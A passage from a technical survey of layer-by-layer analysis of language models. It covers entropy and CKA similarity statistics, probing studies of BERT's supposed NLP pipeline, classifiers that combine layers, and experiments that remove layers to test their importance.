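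Skean and colleagues computed seven statistics to explain this. Effective rank, prompt entropy and dataset entropy describe how widely activations spread. Prompt entropy is the logarithm of the eigenvalue version of effective rank, computed over the tokens of one prompt. Dataset entropy is the same calculation over a set of prompts, with one averaged vector for each. Curvature is the average angle by which the path through successive token vectors turns. InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME test whether altered copies of a prompt, such as ones with random typing errors, stay recognisably alike.

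In Pythia-410M, prompt entropy dips strongly in the middle layers. BERT's stays high throughout, and Mamba's curve is flatter than Pythia's. Pythia's dip would somewhat lower an average over layers, but the average would not show that the compression is concentrated in the middle. The dip also depends on where in the layer the researcher measures. It appears after the attention or MLP output is added to the residual stream, while the outputs themselves are only mildly compressed.

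Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next item in a sequence. Their best evidence comes from vision models. Accuracy kept rising towards the final layers in four transformers trained in other ways, while AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, had an entropy dip and was most accurate in its middle layers. But Mamba is also autoregressive, and its flatter curve suggests that the training objective isn't the whole explanation.

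Architecture affects other statistics differently. Jiang and colleagues (see the first section) studied 25 embedding models and six base language models on 30 tasks. One of their methods finds the main directions of the activations at each layer and tracks how this set of directions rotates through the network. They use "curvature" for how sharply this path bends from layer to layer, while Skean and colleagues use it for the path from token to token within a single layer. Another statistic, retention, is the overlap between an example's nearest neighbours in adjacent layers. The table gives Jiang and colleagues' results for encoder-based embedders, which resemble BERT; decoder-based embedders, which come from left-to-right language models; and base models.

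| Family | Mean curvature, classification | Mean curvature, retrieval | Relative depth of peak | Late minus early retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder embedders | 0.137 | 0.132 | 0.56 | +0.015 |
| Decoder embedders | 0.142 | 0.132 | 0.89 | +0.144 |
| Base models | 0.346 | 0.345 | 0.78 | +0.121 |

Encoder and decoder embedders have nearly the same mean curvature, and on retrieval tasks their means are equal to three decimal places. Their layer-by-layer profiles are quite different, with curvature peaking just past the middle in one kind and close to the end in the other. A peak's position can be unreliable if the profile is nearly flat, but retention supports the distinction, because neighbours become more stable towards the end in decoder embedders and hardly at all in encoder embedders. The mean still separates the embedders from the base models, whose curvature is more than twice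 as high on these tasks.

Which layers of a left-to-right model are most distinctive also depends on the statistic. They are in the middle when measured by entropy and near the end when measured by the bending of the model's main directions. The statistics that best track performance differ between models. Across the layers of Pythia-410M, DiME, curvature and InfoNCE had the strongest association with task scores, while LiDAR and dataset entropy had the strongest association in BERT.

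A single number per model, the distance between the main directions at the input and those at the output, correlated fairly well with the embedders' benchmark scores. The average rank correlation was 0.64, and the correlation was statistically significant on 28 of 30 tasks. This distance is measured directly from input to output, not averaged over layers. A network that rotated its activations a long way and then back would have a high average movement per layer but a small distance from input to output.

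### Corresponding layers in different models

Profiles of different models are only comparable if their layers correspond in some way. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, tested this on 24 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model, took the activations at the last token, and found each text's ten nearest neighbours at every layer. Their similarity score for two layers is the average fraction of these neighbours that the two layers share, which would be about 0.5% by chance.

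For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model shared six, but layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model had none in common. Many of the neighbours at Llama's layer 10 and Gemma's layer 20 ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so the shared structure may sometimes reflect superficial features.

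Wolfram and Schein compared all layers of one model with all layers of another and found higher similarity at matching relative depths for every pair of models. They repeated the significance test by resampling blocks of neighbouring layers, because nearby layers are not independent. The largest p-value for any pair was 0.005. The result was weaker when one model was given English books and the other was given German translations.

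Averaging similarity over all pairs of layers in two models would hide nearly all of this. For example, if two 32-layer models had a similarity of 0.5 between each layer and its counterpart and 0.1 between all other pairs, the average would be 0.11, because only 32 of the 1,024 comparisons are between counterparts. That is barely above the 0.10 it would be if counterparts were no more similar than other pairs.

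But relative depth is only an approximate guide. When Wolfram and Schein compared the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B with the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the early layers matched almost one to one, while the larger model's middle layers corresponded to far fewer layers in the smaller one. If layers matched strictly by relative depth, layer 10 of Mistral-7B would correspond to layer 25 of the Llama model. Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of any size need a similar number of layers to parse their input, which would fit proposals that inference happens in stages.

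This complicates a finding about large models in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025). Bogdan used probes instead of a passive statistic to measure how well each layer represented whether two items were related and whether a four-item analogy was valid. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, probe accuracy peaked around layers 12–16, dropped, and peaked again around layers 25–33. The two peaks were clearest in the attention and MLP updates. The 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B had a single peak for item relations, around layers 8–12. This peak matches the larger model's second peak in relative depth but is closer to the first by layer number, so it's hard to tell which of the larger model's peaks is new.

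Bogdan attributes the double peak to scale, but the evidence is one large model and one small one from different Llama releases, which may differ in more than size. In a loose parallel from passive measurement, Valeriani and colleagues saw a second peak of intrinsic dimension in the larger image models but not in the smallest. In either case, averaging over layers would remove both peaks.

### Changes that don't affect the output

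A large change in a statistic may have little effect on the network's output. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose vectors are perpendicular and equally long, so that its effective rank (from eigenvalues) is 100 and its prompt entropy is 4.6. If a layer makes one vector 100 times longer and leaves the rest unchanged, the effective rank falls to about 1.1 and the prompt entropy to 0.1. Most transformers normalise each token's vector before the next layer uses it, so that layer would receive almost exactly the same input as without the change.

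A layer that leaves a statistic unchanged may still be important. Jiang and colleagues used their profiles to decide which layers to delete, in tests on five models and three tasks. Removing the 20% of eligible layers that best preserved nearest neighbours lowered scores by an average of 15.5%, and removing the 20% that rotated the main directions least lowered them by 21.3%. Removing the same number at random lowered them by only 12.1%. A third rule, which removed layers whose grouping of the examples already resembled the final layer's, lowered them by 6.1%. The cosine score can be a poor guide to layer removal for similar reasons.

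CKA, the similarity measure from the first section, has the best-documented weaknesses. Kornblith and colleagues used it to match layers across architectures and to identify networks with too much depth. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, later proved that a simple change can make it collapse. Take two identical sets of activations and move a group of points in one of them a long way in a single direction. As the distance grows, the CKA between the two sets approaches

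(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖² / average squared length) · √R

where ρ is the share of points in the smaller group, whether or not that is the group that moved, m is that group's mean vector before the move, and R is the participation ratio, another count of the directions in which the points spread. With a single outlier of typical length among 10,000 points and R = 100, CKA falls from 1 to about 0.001. If the next layer's weights ignore the direction of the move, the network's output stays exactly the same. A similar move can separate two classes further, so that the same linear classifier still works while CKA reports little similarity.

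The problem also occurs without deliberate manipulation. Davari and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues that traced the high CKA between later layers of large networks to a few dominant data points. Davari and colleagues also cite the opposite failure, in which removing low-variance directions noticeably reduces probe accuracy but hardly changes CKA. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that Davari and colleagues could adjust several layers to produce CKA values chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the network's behavior.

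High CKA between adjacent layers is therefore weak evidence that the later one is redundant. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) claims only that high similarity among late layers indicates little further refinement of features, and acknowledges that it doesn't mean those layers are identity mappings. Even this claim could be wrong if a few data points dominate the CKA score, so researchers should check whether the similarity remains high without those points.

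Model stitching tests function more directly. It joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained connection and checks whether the combined network works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that similarity measured this way could differ considerably from similarity measured by a version of CKA.

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) checked whether similarity measures respond to the differences that affect probe accuracy. In BERT, probe accuracy depends strongly on the layer and only weakly on the random seed, and CKA tracked such differences better than an older measure based on canonical correlations. A later benchmark described in the survey compared more than 20 similarity measures with differences in accuracy and predictions, and none was consistently the best.

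## Classifiers trained on one layer or on several

Norms, ranks and dimensions describe how a layer's activations are arranged, but not what information they carry. To find out where a network represents a particular property, such as each word's part of speech, researchers usually train classifiers called probes. They can train a separate probe on each layer and compare accuracies from the first layer to the last, or train one probe on many layers at once. With the second method, they still have to work out which layers mattered, and the best-known attempt to do so reduced each property to one average layer.

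### The language pipeline in BERT

Older language software often worked in stages, labelling parts of speech first, then analysing the grammar and then the meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, argued that BERT represents the same steps, and that researchers can locate them in particular regions of the network. They probed for eight properties:

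- parts of speech
- phrases (constituents)
- grammatical dependencies between words
- named entities
- semantic roles, or who did what to whom
- coreference, or which expressions refer to the same thing
- proto-roles, which describe a participant's part in an event in more detail
- relations between entities

Their first measure uses one probe per task, which receives a mixture of all the layers:

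mixture = γ Σ s_ℓ h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is a token's activation vector after layer ℓ (with layer 0 as the input embedding), γ is an overall scale, and the weights s_ℓ are positive and sum to 1. Training adjusts the weights together with the probe, so a large weight suggests that a layer is useful for the task. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s_ℓ

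The second measure uses a series of probes. The first reads only the lowest layers, and each later probe gets one more layer than the last. If Δ_ℓ is the change in score when layer ℓ joins the mixture, then

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

with both sums running from layer 1 to the last. From these numbers, Tenney and colleagues read off an order in which parts of speech come first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference.

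Both measures average over layer numbers. In a 24-layer BERT, a task with half its weight on layer 2 and half on layer 22 has a centre of gravity of 12, although layer 12 has no weight. A task with all its weight on layer 12 has the same centre of gravity, as does a task with equal weight on every layer from 0 to 24. The standard deviation of the layer number would distinguish the three cases, since it is 10 in the first, 0 in the second and about 7.2 in the third.

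Large models can come close to the first case. Bogdan found a double peak in an 80-layer Llama model, at layers 12–16 and 25–33. The blog post *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results* reports the same double peak in Qwen-2.5-72B. A task with equal weight at the middle of each peak would have an average layer of 21.5, which lies in the dip between them.

The expected layer can also mislead when adding a layer lowers a probe's score, which makes Δ negative. Suppose the score rises by 10 points at layer 1 and 3 points at layer 10. The expected layer is 40/13, or about 3.1. If the score then drops by 1 point at layer 20, the expected layer falls to 20/12, or about 1.7, so a small loss late in the network makes BERT appear to handle the task earlier.

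### Re-testing the order

Tenney and colleagues judged the order by inspecting the numbers. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested it statistically. They calculated how strongly several summaries of the published results correlate with the pipeline order of the eight tasks:

| Summary of each task | Correlation with pipeline order | p-value |
|---|---|---|
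| Centre of gravity | 0.319 | 0.44 |
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| How unevenly the gains Δ fall across layers | −0.869 | 0.005 |
| How consistently the gains shrink with depth | −0.793 | 0.02 |

The expected layer follows the pipeline closely, but the centre of gravity barely does. The centre of gravity's correlation is 0.319, and with only eight tasks its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.84. That result doesn't support the pipeline, but it isn't strong evidence against it.

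The third row suggests another explanation for the high correlation of the expected layer. Gains on semantic tasks are spread more evenly over the layers, and that alone raises the expected layer. Two invented tasks in a 24-layer model illustrate this. The first makes 75% of its gain at layer 1 and the rest in equal steps over all 24 layers, so its expected layer is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12.5, or about 3.9. The second makes 50% at layer 1 and the rest in equal steps, which gives about 6.8. The second task therefore appears nearly three layers deeper, even though layer 1 helps most in both.

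In all eight tasks, the largest measured gain comes within the first four layers, and in six of them it comes at the first layer. Niu and colleagues conclude that the pipeline fits the data no better than a model in which surface, syntactic and semantic information are present side by side throughout the network, with semantic information spread most evenly. They also found that a task's difficulty is closely related to how widely its gains are spread (a correlation of magnitude 0.88), so difficulty could produce much of the apparent order.

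One objection to averaging layer numbers at all is that they are ordinal. Layer 3 comes after layer 2 and layer 22 after layer 21, but the two steps may involve different amounts of processing. The spacing between layers can decide which task comes first. If task A has all its weight on layer 10, and task B has half on layer 2 and half on layer 16, then B's average of 9 puts it before A. But if the layers from 10 to 16 do so much that layer 16 belongs at position 30 on a scale of processing, B's average becomes 16 and A comes first. The order is the same under every spacing only if the task that comes first has at least as much of its weight in the first n layers as the other task, for every n.

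Niu and colleagues call the average a fallacy, which seems a little too strong. An average layer number describes position in the stack well, but it becomes misleading when a researcher treats it as a measure of how much processing a task needs.

Niu and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study by Jawahar and colleagues, which had trained a separate probe on each layer of the 12-layer BERT and placed surface information at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Probes for the two surface tasks are most accurate at layers 3 and 4. The three syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and the five semantic tasks at layers 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12. The rank correlation between a task's best layer and its place in this pipeline is 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the surface tasks, so most of the study's evidence for a pipeline shows only that surface properties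 come early.

Even for a single task, the best layer can be hard to identify. On the verb-tense task, accuracy at layers 6 and 11 differs by only 0.3 percentage points. An accuracy near 90% on 10,000 test sentences has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a different set of sentences could easily change which layer scores higher, although comparing two layers on the same sentences is somewhat more precise than this standard error suggests.

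### Different sentences, seeds and context lengths

Tenney and colleagues' mixture uses the same weights for every sentence in a task. Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc that chooses new weights for each sentence, first over the tokens in each layer and then over the layers. They trained it on all ten of Jawahar and colleagues' tasks with 20 random seeds and saved the results from 30 rounds of training per seed, giving 600 measurements per task. The correlation between best layer and pipeline position was 0.503 with the surface tasks included and 0.134 without them, close to their other result.

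The layer with the most weight also varied from sentence to sentence. Its standard deviation was at least one layer in six of the ten tasks, and 2.4 layers for verb tense, in a model with only 12 layers. Changing only the random seed also changed the amount of variation. On the task of detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the best layer had a standard deviation of 2.16 with one seed and 0.78 with another. Only the first of these seeds produced a cluster of sentences for which layer 12 was best.

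The token weights were steadier than the layer weights. For nearly every task, GridLoc put most of its weight on the same word in every layer, and the choice made linguistic sense, such as the verb for tense and the subject noun for the number of the subject. Because GridLoc is a trained probe, its weights show where information was useful to the probe, which may not be where BERT does its processing.

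Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, found that a task's expected layer also averages over examples with different context lengths. They define context length as the distance between the first and last token that a prediction involves. A dependency between neighbouring words has a short context, while a pronoun that refers back to the start of a paragraph has a long one. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer contexts. If one task's test set contains mostly long contexts and another's mostly short ones, part of the difference between their expected layers comes from context length.

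Slobodkin and colleagues found that differences in context length can reverse the order of dependencies and named entities. Dependencies had the lower expected layer within each of four ranges of context length. But when the comparison included only dependencies with a context length of 9 or more and only entities with a context length of 3 to 5, dependencies had the higher expected layer. This is another example of Simpson's paradox, with context length in place of network depth.

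Slobodkin and colleagues chose that mixture to make the point, and real test sets are less extreme, but lengths also matter with more natural mixtures. When they gave both tasks in a pair the same distribution of lengths, one gap that had been close to zero grew by 1.24 layers, and another shrank by 0.73 layers, or 86%. They obtained 196 different orders of their seven tasks when they allowed every possible mixture of lengths for each task.

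Seven tasks can come in 5,040 orders, and no choice of lengths produces 96% of them, so BERT's layers evidently constrain the order. It's less clear whether the constraint has to do with meaning. Coreference often connects distant words, and if BERT needs more layers to connect distant words, coreference will come late in ordinary text whether or not BERT treats it as semantic. Slobodkin and colleagues recommend plotting the expected layer separately for each range of lengths, which would distinguish the two explanations.

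### The pipeline in newer models

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) trained probes for four tasks on a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one and found roughly the original order in both. The most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model, so the same layer number may not correspond to the same stage in two models. A closer look at part-of-speech tagging also showed that the order was less neat than it first appeared.

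Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, extended the work to 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and to six languages. They trained separate probes on each layer's residual stream for a word's lemma, or dictionary form (the same for "walk" and "walked"), and for its inflection (the same for "walked" and "jumped"). With linear probes, accuracy on the lemma started at 0.8–1.0 and declined with depth, falling from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-Large and from 0.95 to 0.25 in models of Turkish. Accuracy on inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at all depths in most languages and was a little lower in Turkish.

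Reducing these profiles to an average layer would again hide their shape. If inflection is equally easy to read at every layer of a 32-layer model, its average layer is 16.5, the middle of the network. The lemma's average would be somewhat earlier. Inflection is just as readable at the first layer as at later ones, but a reader who had only the two averages might conclude that the model identifies the word first and works out its grammar later.

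Li and Subramani also used control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced to check whether a probe has memorised its training data. They assigned each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. The labels have no pattern, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. The probes for inflection did much better on the real labels than on the arbitrary ones, but the gap was smaller for the lemma probes. High accuracy on the lemma in early layers may therefore come in large part from probes memorising word vectors. That would still be evidence that the early layers keep words distinct, but weaker evidence that they organise words by lemma.

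*Echoes of BERT*, an interim version of the paper, made the broader claim, based on eight tasks, that modern models still represent syntax in early layers, entities and meaning in middle layers, and coreference and relations in late layers. The abstract of the final version (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports only the results on word identity and inflection. Those results support the general idea that models of very different sizes share a layer-by-layer organisation. They give less support to the pipeline itself, because basic grammar, one of its earliest steps, remains readable through the final layer.

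Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, looked for a broader order, among kinds of task rather than grammatical properties. Linear probes on four instruction-tuned models could recognise some categories of prompt, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning, at earlier layers than others. The models differed more towards the final layers, where probe accuracy dropped in Mistral-7B. There were only 215 prompts for 16 categories, or about 13 per category. Early recognition by a probe also doesn't mean that the model reasons early, since a prompt about navigation is likely to contain words such as "left" and "north", which the probe could use to recognise the category.

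Penn, who co-wrote the 2022 criticism of the pipeline, has since found some support for it without using probes. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) measured the angle between one token's vector and every other token's vector in a text, then tested whether the angle predicts the other vector's length. They call the token an attracting magnet if vectors that point the same way as its own tend to be longer, and a repelling magnet if they tend to be shorter. A magnet's strength is the share of the variation in length that the angle explains.

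In the early layers of five models, including versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama, function words such as "the" and "of" tended to be repelling magnets. The correlation between a token's magnet score and whether it was a content or function word reached 0.8, then declined in deeper layers. This is good evidence that early layers process the two kinds of word differently, a distinction no classifier could have introduced, but it doesn't by itself show that meaning comes later.

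For that, Liu and colleagues ran a removal test on versions of BERT that they had fine-tuned for particular tasks. They replaced the vectors of strong magnets with zeros, repelling ones in early layers and attracting ones in late layers, and compared the damage with that from removing equally many random tokens. Accuracies were:

| Layer | Tokens removed | Part-of-speech tagging | Sentiment classification |
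|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| 1 | Repelling magnets | 6.8% | 61.1% |
| 12 | Random | 92.9% | 90.4% |
| 12 | Attracting magnets | 90.2% | 69.6% |

Early removal is much worse for tagging, a syntactic task, and late removal is much worse for sentiment, a semantic one. But the tasks also differ in the form of their answers. Tagging needs one answer per token, and by layer 12 a token's own vector may already hold its tag, so removing other tokens can do little harm. Sentiment needs one answer for the whole text, which can depend on many tokens until the end. A syntactic task with one answer per sentence would show whether syntax or the form of the answer explains the difference. The test also changes the kind of magnet along with the depth, and it covers only BERT.

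### Readouts that combine layers

Researchers who only want to detect a property don't need to know which layer it comes from, and they have good reason to read several layers at once. The gain depends on how they combine the layers. For example, suppose a property x is either +1 or −1, and two layers share the same random noise n, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 3. One number in the first layer equals x + n, and one number in the second equals n.

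A probe that guesses x from the sign of the first layer's number, x + n, is right about 63% of the time. The second layer's number, n, does no better than chance. Their average, x/2 + n, gives about 57%, which is worse than the first layer alone. A probe that receives both numbers separately can subtract the second from the first to get exactly x, so it is right every time. The second layer contains no information about x on its own, but the probe needs it to remove the noise.

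Tenney and colleagues' mixture could not subtract one layer from another, since its weights are all positive. In a probe that can subtract, a large weight on a layer is not evidence that the layer contains the property. The largest weight might well be on a layer that contains only noise.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) report real measurements of the same kind in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. They wanted to tell whether a document in a model's prompt had also been in its training data, in which case the model might be relying on memory rather than on the document. They ran nine models with and without each document and, at each layer, took the difference between the two activation vectors at the last token. One of their tests used only the norm of this difference. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a random training document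 above a random new one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Input to the classifier | AUC, mean of nine models |
|---|---|
| Norm averaged over layers | 0.590 |
| Norm at the best single layer | 0.686 |
| Norms of all selected layers, kept separate | 0.812 |

The three methods rank in the same order in all nine models. In two of the models, the average over layers did worse than chance. If anything, the comparison favors the single layer, because picking the best of many layers after seeing their scores tends to overstate how well that layer performs.

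Yu and colleagues' main detector uses the direction of the difference instead of its length, with one number per layer. The best single layer does worse than this full detector in Llama-3.1-8B (0.753 against 0.778) and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (0.843 against 0.951), but better in Mistral-7B (0.892 against 0.869) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.902 against 0.784). These figures only partly support their statement that the full detector does better. The single-layer results also come from 50 documents, compared with 250 for the full detector, and those probes used 64 numbers from each layer. The comparison of norms is better evidence for combining layers because it holds the data and the statistic fixed.

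When Yu and colleagues removed one layer at a time from the detector, AUC never fell by more than 0.006, so the other layers could almost completely make up for any missing one. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing layer 14 raised AUC by 0.060. They describe layer 14 as that model's best single layer, although layer 10 scores highest in their own layer-by-layer results. Either way, a layer that works well alone can make a combined detector worse, particularly when the detector learns its weights from only 250 examples.

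Keeping one number per layer also limits accuracy. When Yu and colleagues instead joined the vectors from all the selected layers into one long vector and reduced it to its eight main directions, mean AUC rose to 0.918, compared with 0.836 for the main detector. But each of the eight numbers mixes many layers, which makes it harder to tell which layers the signal comes from.

It's also uncertain what the classifiers detect. The training documents were Wikipedia passages from before March 2017, and the others dated from after January 2018, so a classifier could partly be detecting the date. When Yu and colleagues matched the documents by topic, the norm-based classifier for Mistral-7B fell from 0.929 to 0.580, while the detector that uses direction held up. On a second Wikipedia benchmark, the direction-based detector fell to chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how that benchmark separates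 training documents from new ones, but it could also mean that their detector needs the two groups to differ in some other way. Combining layers clearly improves prediction of the label here, but that doesn't settle whether the label reflects memory.

Activation oracles, a more flexible kind of readout, are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, usually from one layer at a time. In preliminary experiments with Qwen3-4B, an oracle given three layers together was up to 7 percentage points more accurate on unfamiliar tasks than a single-layer oracle, and one given six layers was up to 11 points more accurate. The largest gains came in recognising the language of a text and telling singular from plural. Early layers may hold this information more clearly than the middle layer the single-layer oracle received. The experiments did not test an oracle on an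 early layer alone, so the improvement may come from access to a better layer rather than from combining several.

### Properties a model holds but may not use

A successful probe shows that a property can be extracted from a layer. In principle, a sufficiently powerful probe could extract any property of the sentence from the input embeddings, because they already contain every word and its position. Later layers can't add information about the sentence, but they can make it easier to extract. How easy it is depends partly on the probe. Li and Subramani found that small neural networks recovered the lemma from deep layers better than linear probes did, so part of the linear probes' decline came from a change in how the model stores the information, not from its loss.

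Niu and colleagues found a related sign of the probe's influence in Tenney and colleagues' results. Each probe in the series has access to every layer the previous probe used plus one more, so it has at least as much information. Yet adding a layer to the mixture often lowers the score. Tenney and colleagues suggested that the new layer causes the probe to overfit. That is plausible, but it means that Δ measures both what the layer contributes and how well the probe learns.

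Even a property that is easy to extract may have no effect on the model's output. If two numbers in the residual stream both indicate whether a noun is plural, and all later layers multiply the second by zero, a probe that uses only the second number can still be perfectly accurate. Changing that number would change the probe's prediction but not the model's output. Probes can also succeed at many successive layers that don't use the information, since whatever an early layer writes to the stream stays there until another layer cancels it. A flat profile like the one for inflection could mean that every layer uses the information, or that one early layer wrote it and the rest left it unchanged.

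Adding noise to a layer is a more direct test, but its result depends on what the researcher measures afterwards. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Yu and colleagues found that single-layer probes at layers 6 and 21 each had an AUC of 0.843. A small amount of noise at layer 6 lowered the full detector's AUC by 0.300, while the same amount at layer 21 lowered it by only 0.019. But noise at layer 6 passes into every later layer, whereas noise at layer 21 leaves the first 20 untouched for the detector to read, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that layer 6 matters more. The test also measures damage to the detector, not to the model's text, so it can't show that the model uses the signal at either layer.

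Steering tests the model's own behaviour by adding a vector that represents a property, such as past tense, to a layer's activations and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Some of the models that Li and Subramani studied compress their middle layers so strongly that one or two directions account for nearly all the variation. In those layers, steering became less effective although probes remained accurate, so probe accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. One possible reason steering became less effective is that the added vector is small relative to the few dominant directions, in which case a larger one might work.

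## Removing layers to find out which ones matter

Unlike probing, removing a layer tests whether the network's own output depends on that layer. In 2024, such tests seemed to show that large language models could do without many of their deeper layers. Later experiments have narrowed that conclusion considerably by showing that a layer that hardly affects one task, or one scoring method, can be vital to another.

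### What removal measures

Skipping a layer removes its update and also changes the input to every layer after it. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, show this by writing out two consecutive layers. If x enters layer 19, and g₁₉ and g₂₀ are the updates of layers 19 and 20, the residual stream after layer 20 is normally

x + g₁₉(x) + g₂₀(x + g₁₉(x))

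Without layer 19 it is

x + g₂₀(x)

Removing layer 19 deletes its update and changes layer 20's, because layer 20 now receives x instead of x + g₁₉(x). Layer 20 never received inputs like this during training, so its update may be wrong in ways that have little to do with what layer 19 contributed. Any error then passes to the layers that follow. Gromov and colleagues therefore expected early layers to be harder to remove than late ones, which have fewer layers after them.

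In this design, a layer's importance is how much worse the network does on a particular test when that layer is removed and the others are left unchanged. This can overstate what a layer does. Suppose one layer adds the same fixed vector to every token and the next layer subtracts it. The first layer adds no information about the text, but removing it would shift the input to every later layer. The measure can also understate a layer's role if other layers compensate for its removal.

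If layer 19's update g₁₉(x) is very small compared with x, then x + g₁₉(x) is almost the same as x, and removing layer 19 should hardly affect layer 20. Much early work on removing layers relied on this assumption, which is also the main justification for the cosine score.

### The case against deep layers

Two papers from March 2024 popularized the idea that some layers are dispensable. Men and colleagues removed the layers with the lowest cosine scores and reported better results than more complicated methods of pruning (cutting parts out of a trained network so that it needs less computation). Gromov and colleagues looked for a run of consecutive layers whose input and output pointed in nearly the same direction at the last token of a text. They deleted the run, then "healed" the network with a little further training.

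On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy stayed almost flat as more layers were removed, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after 45–55% of the layers were removed in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. The layers that changed the direction of their input least were usually deep ones, though not the very last. After healing, deleting the deepest layers except the last worked nearly as well as choosing layers by how little they changed direction.

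But Gromov and colleagues also found that any amount of pruning lowered Llama-2-70B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. They suggested that shallow layers are critical for storing knowledge and deep layers matter more for reasoning.

Healing complicates the interpretation. Without it, deleting the deepest layers of Llama-2-70B quickly brought MMLU accuracy close to guessing. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that removing four layers from the end raised perplexity to 62 in a Mistral model and 2,467 in a Qwen model. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between.)

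Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, found that after healing, it can make almost no difference which layers were removed. When they removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers at random and then healed the model, it did about as well as when they had chosen the layers carefully. The choice did matter when they removed half. A test with healing therefore mostly shows whether the remaining layers can be trained to compensate for the missing ones, which is useful for compression but weaker evidence of what the original network was doing.

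Removing one layer at a time, without retraining, is closer to the interpretability question. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* found that 21 of the 31 layers it could test in the 32-layer LLaMA-2-7B each raised perplexity by less than 0.5 when removed alone. Most layers are individually dispensable by that standard, but this doesn't mean that all 21 could be removed together.

### Four proposed stages of inference

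Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and swapped neighbouring layers. The models still gave 72–95% of their original top predictions. That range evidently excludes the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The final layers were also sensitive, while the middle layers were robust. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so their exact order seems to matter less than having both.

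Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements, on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, to propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join pieces of words and names into units | Extreme sensitivity to deletion; attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about meaning | Probes for word meaning peak in middle layers, but next-token predictions are still vague |
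| Prediction ensembling | Turn that information into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Rule out unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens become common near the end |

Deletion alone shows only that the models are sensitive to losing early and late layers and robust to losing middle ones. The boundary between the second and third stages comes from neuron counts and from the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an intermediate layer to get a prediction from it. The last stage has some experimental support, because running blocks of layers from the second half twice made the models' predictions more confident, as one would expect if those layers sharpen an existing prediction.

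Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the four stages are approximate, that one layer may belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. They attribute the middle layers' robustness to removal partly to several pathways contributing to the same prediction. If that's right, a middle layer can be useful and still score close to zero when removed, because other layers do similar work.

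### Late layers and the current token

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B add much less to the residual stream, relative to its size, than those in the first half. To follow up, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the updates of later layers and the output probabilities.

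Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on the updates of the layers after it. Skipping one only for the earlier part of a text had even less effect on later tokens, and for most of these layers it made almost no difference. But late layers were about as important as early ones for the prediction at the current token.

The second half therefore makes smaller updates and has less influence on other layers, but its effect on the next token is no smaller. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers mostly refine the probabilities for the current prediction, each fairly independently. Logit lens results support this, since intermediate predictions start to converge on the final one at about the same depth. A researcher who measured only the size of the updates could easily have concluded that the second half was nearly useless.

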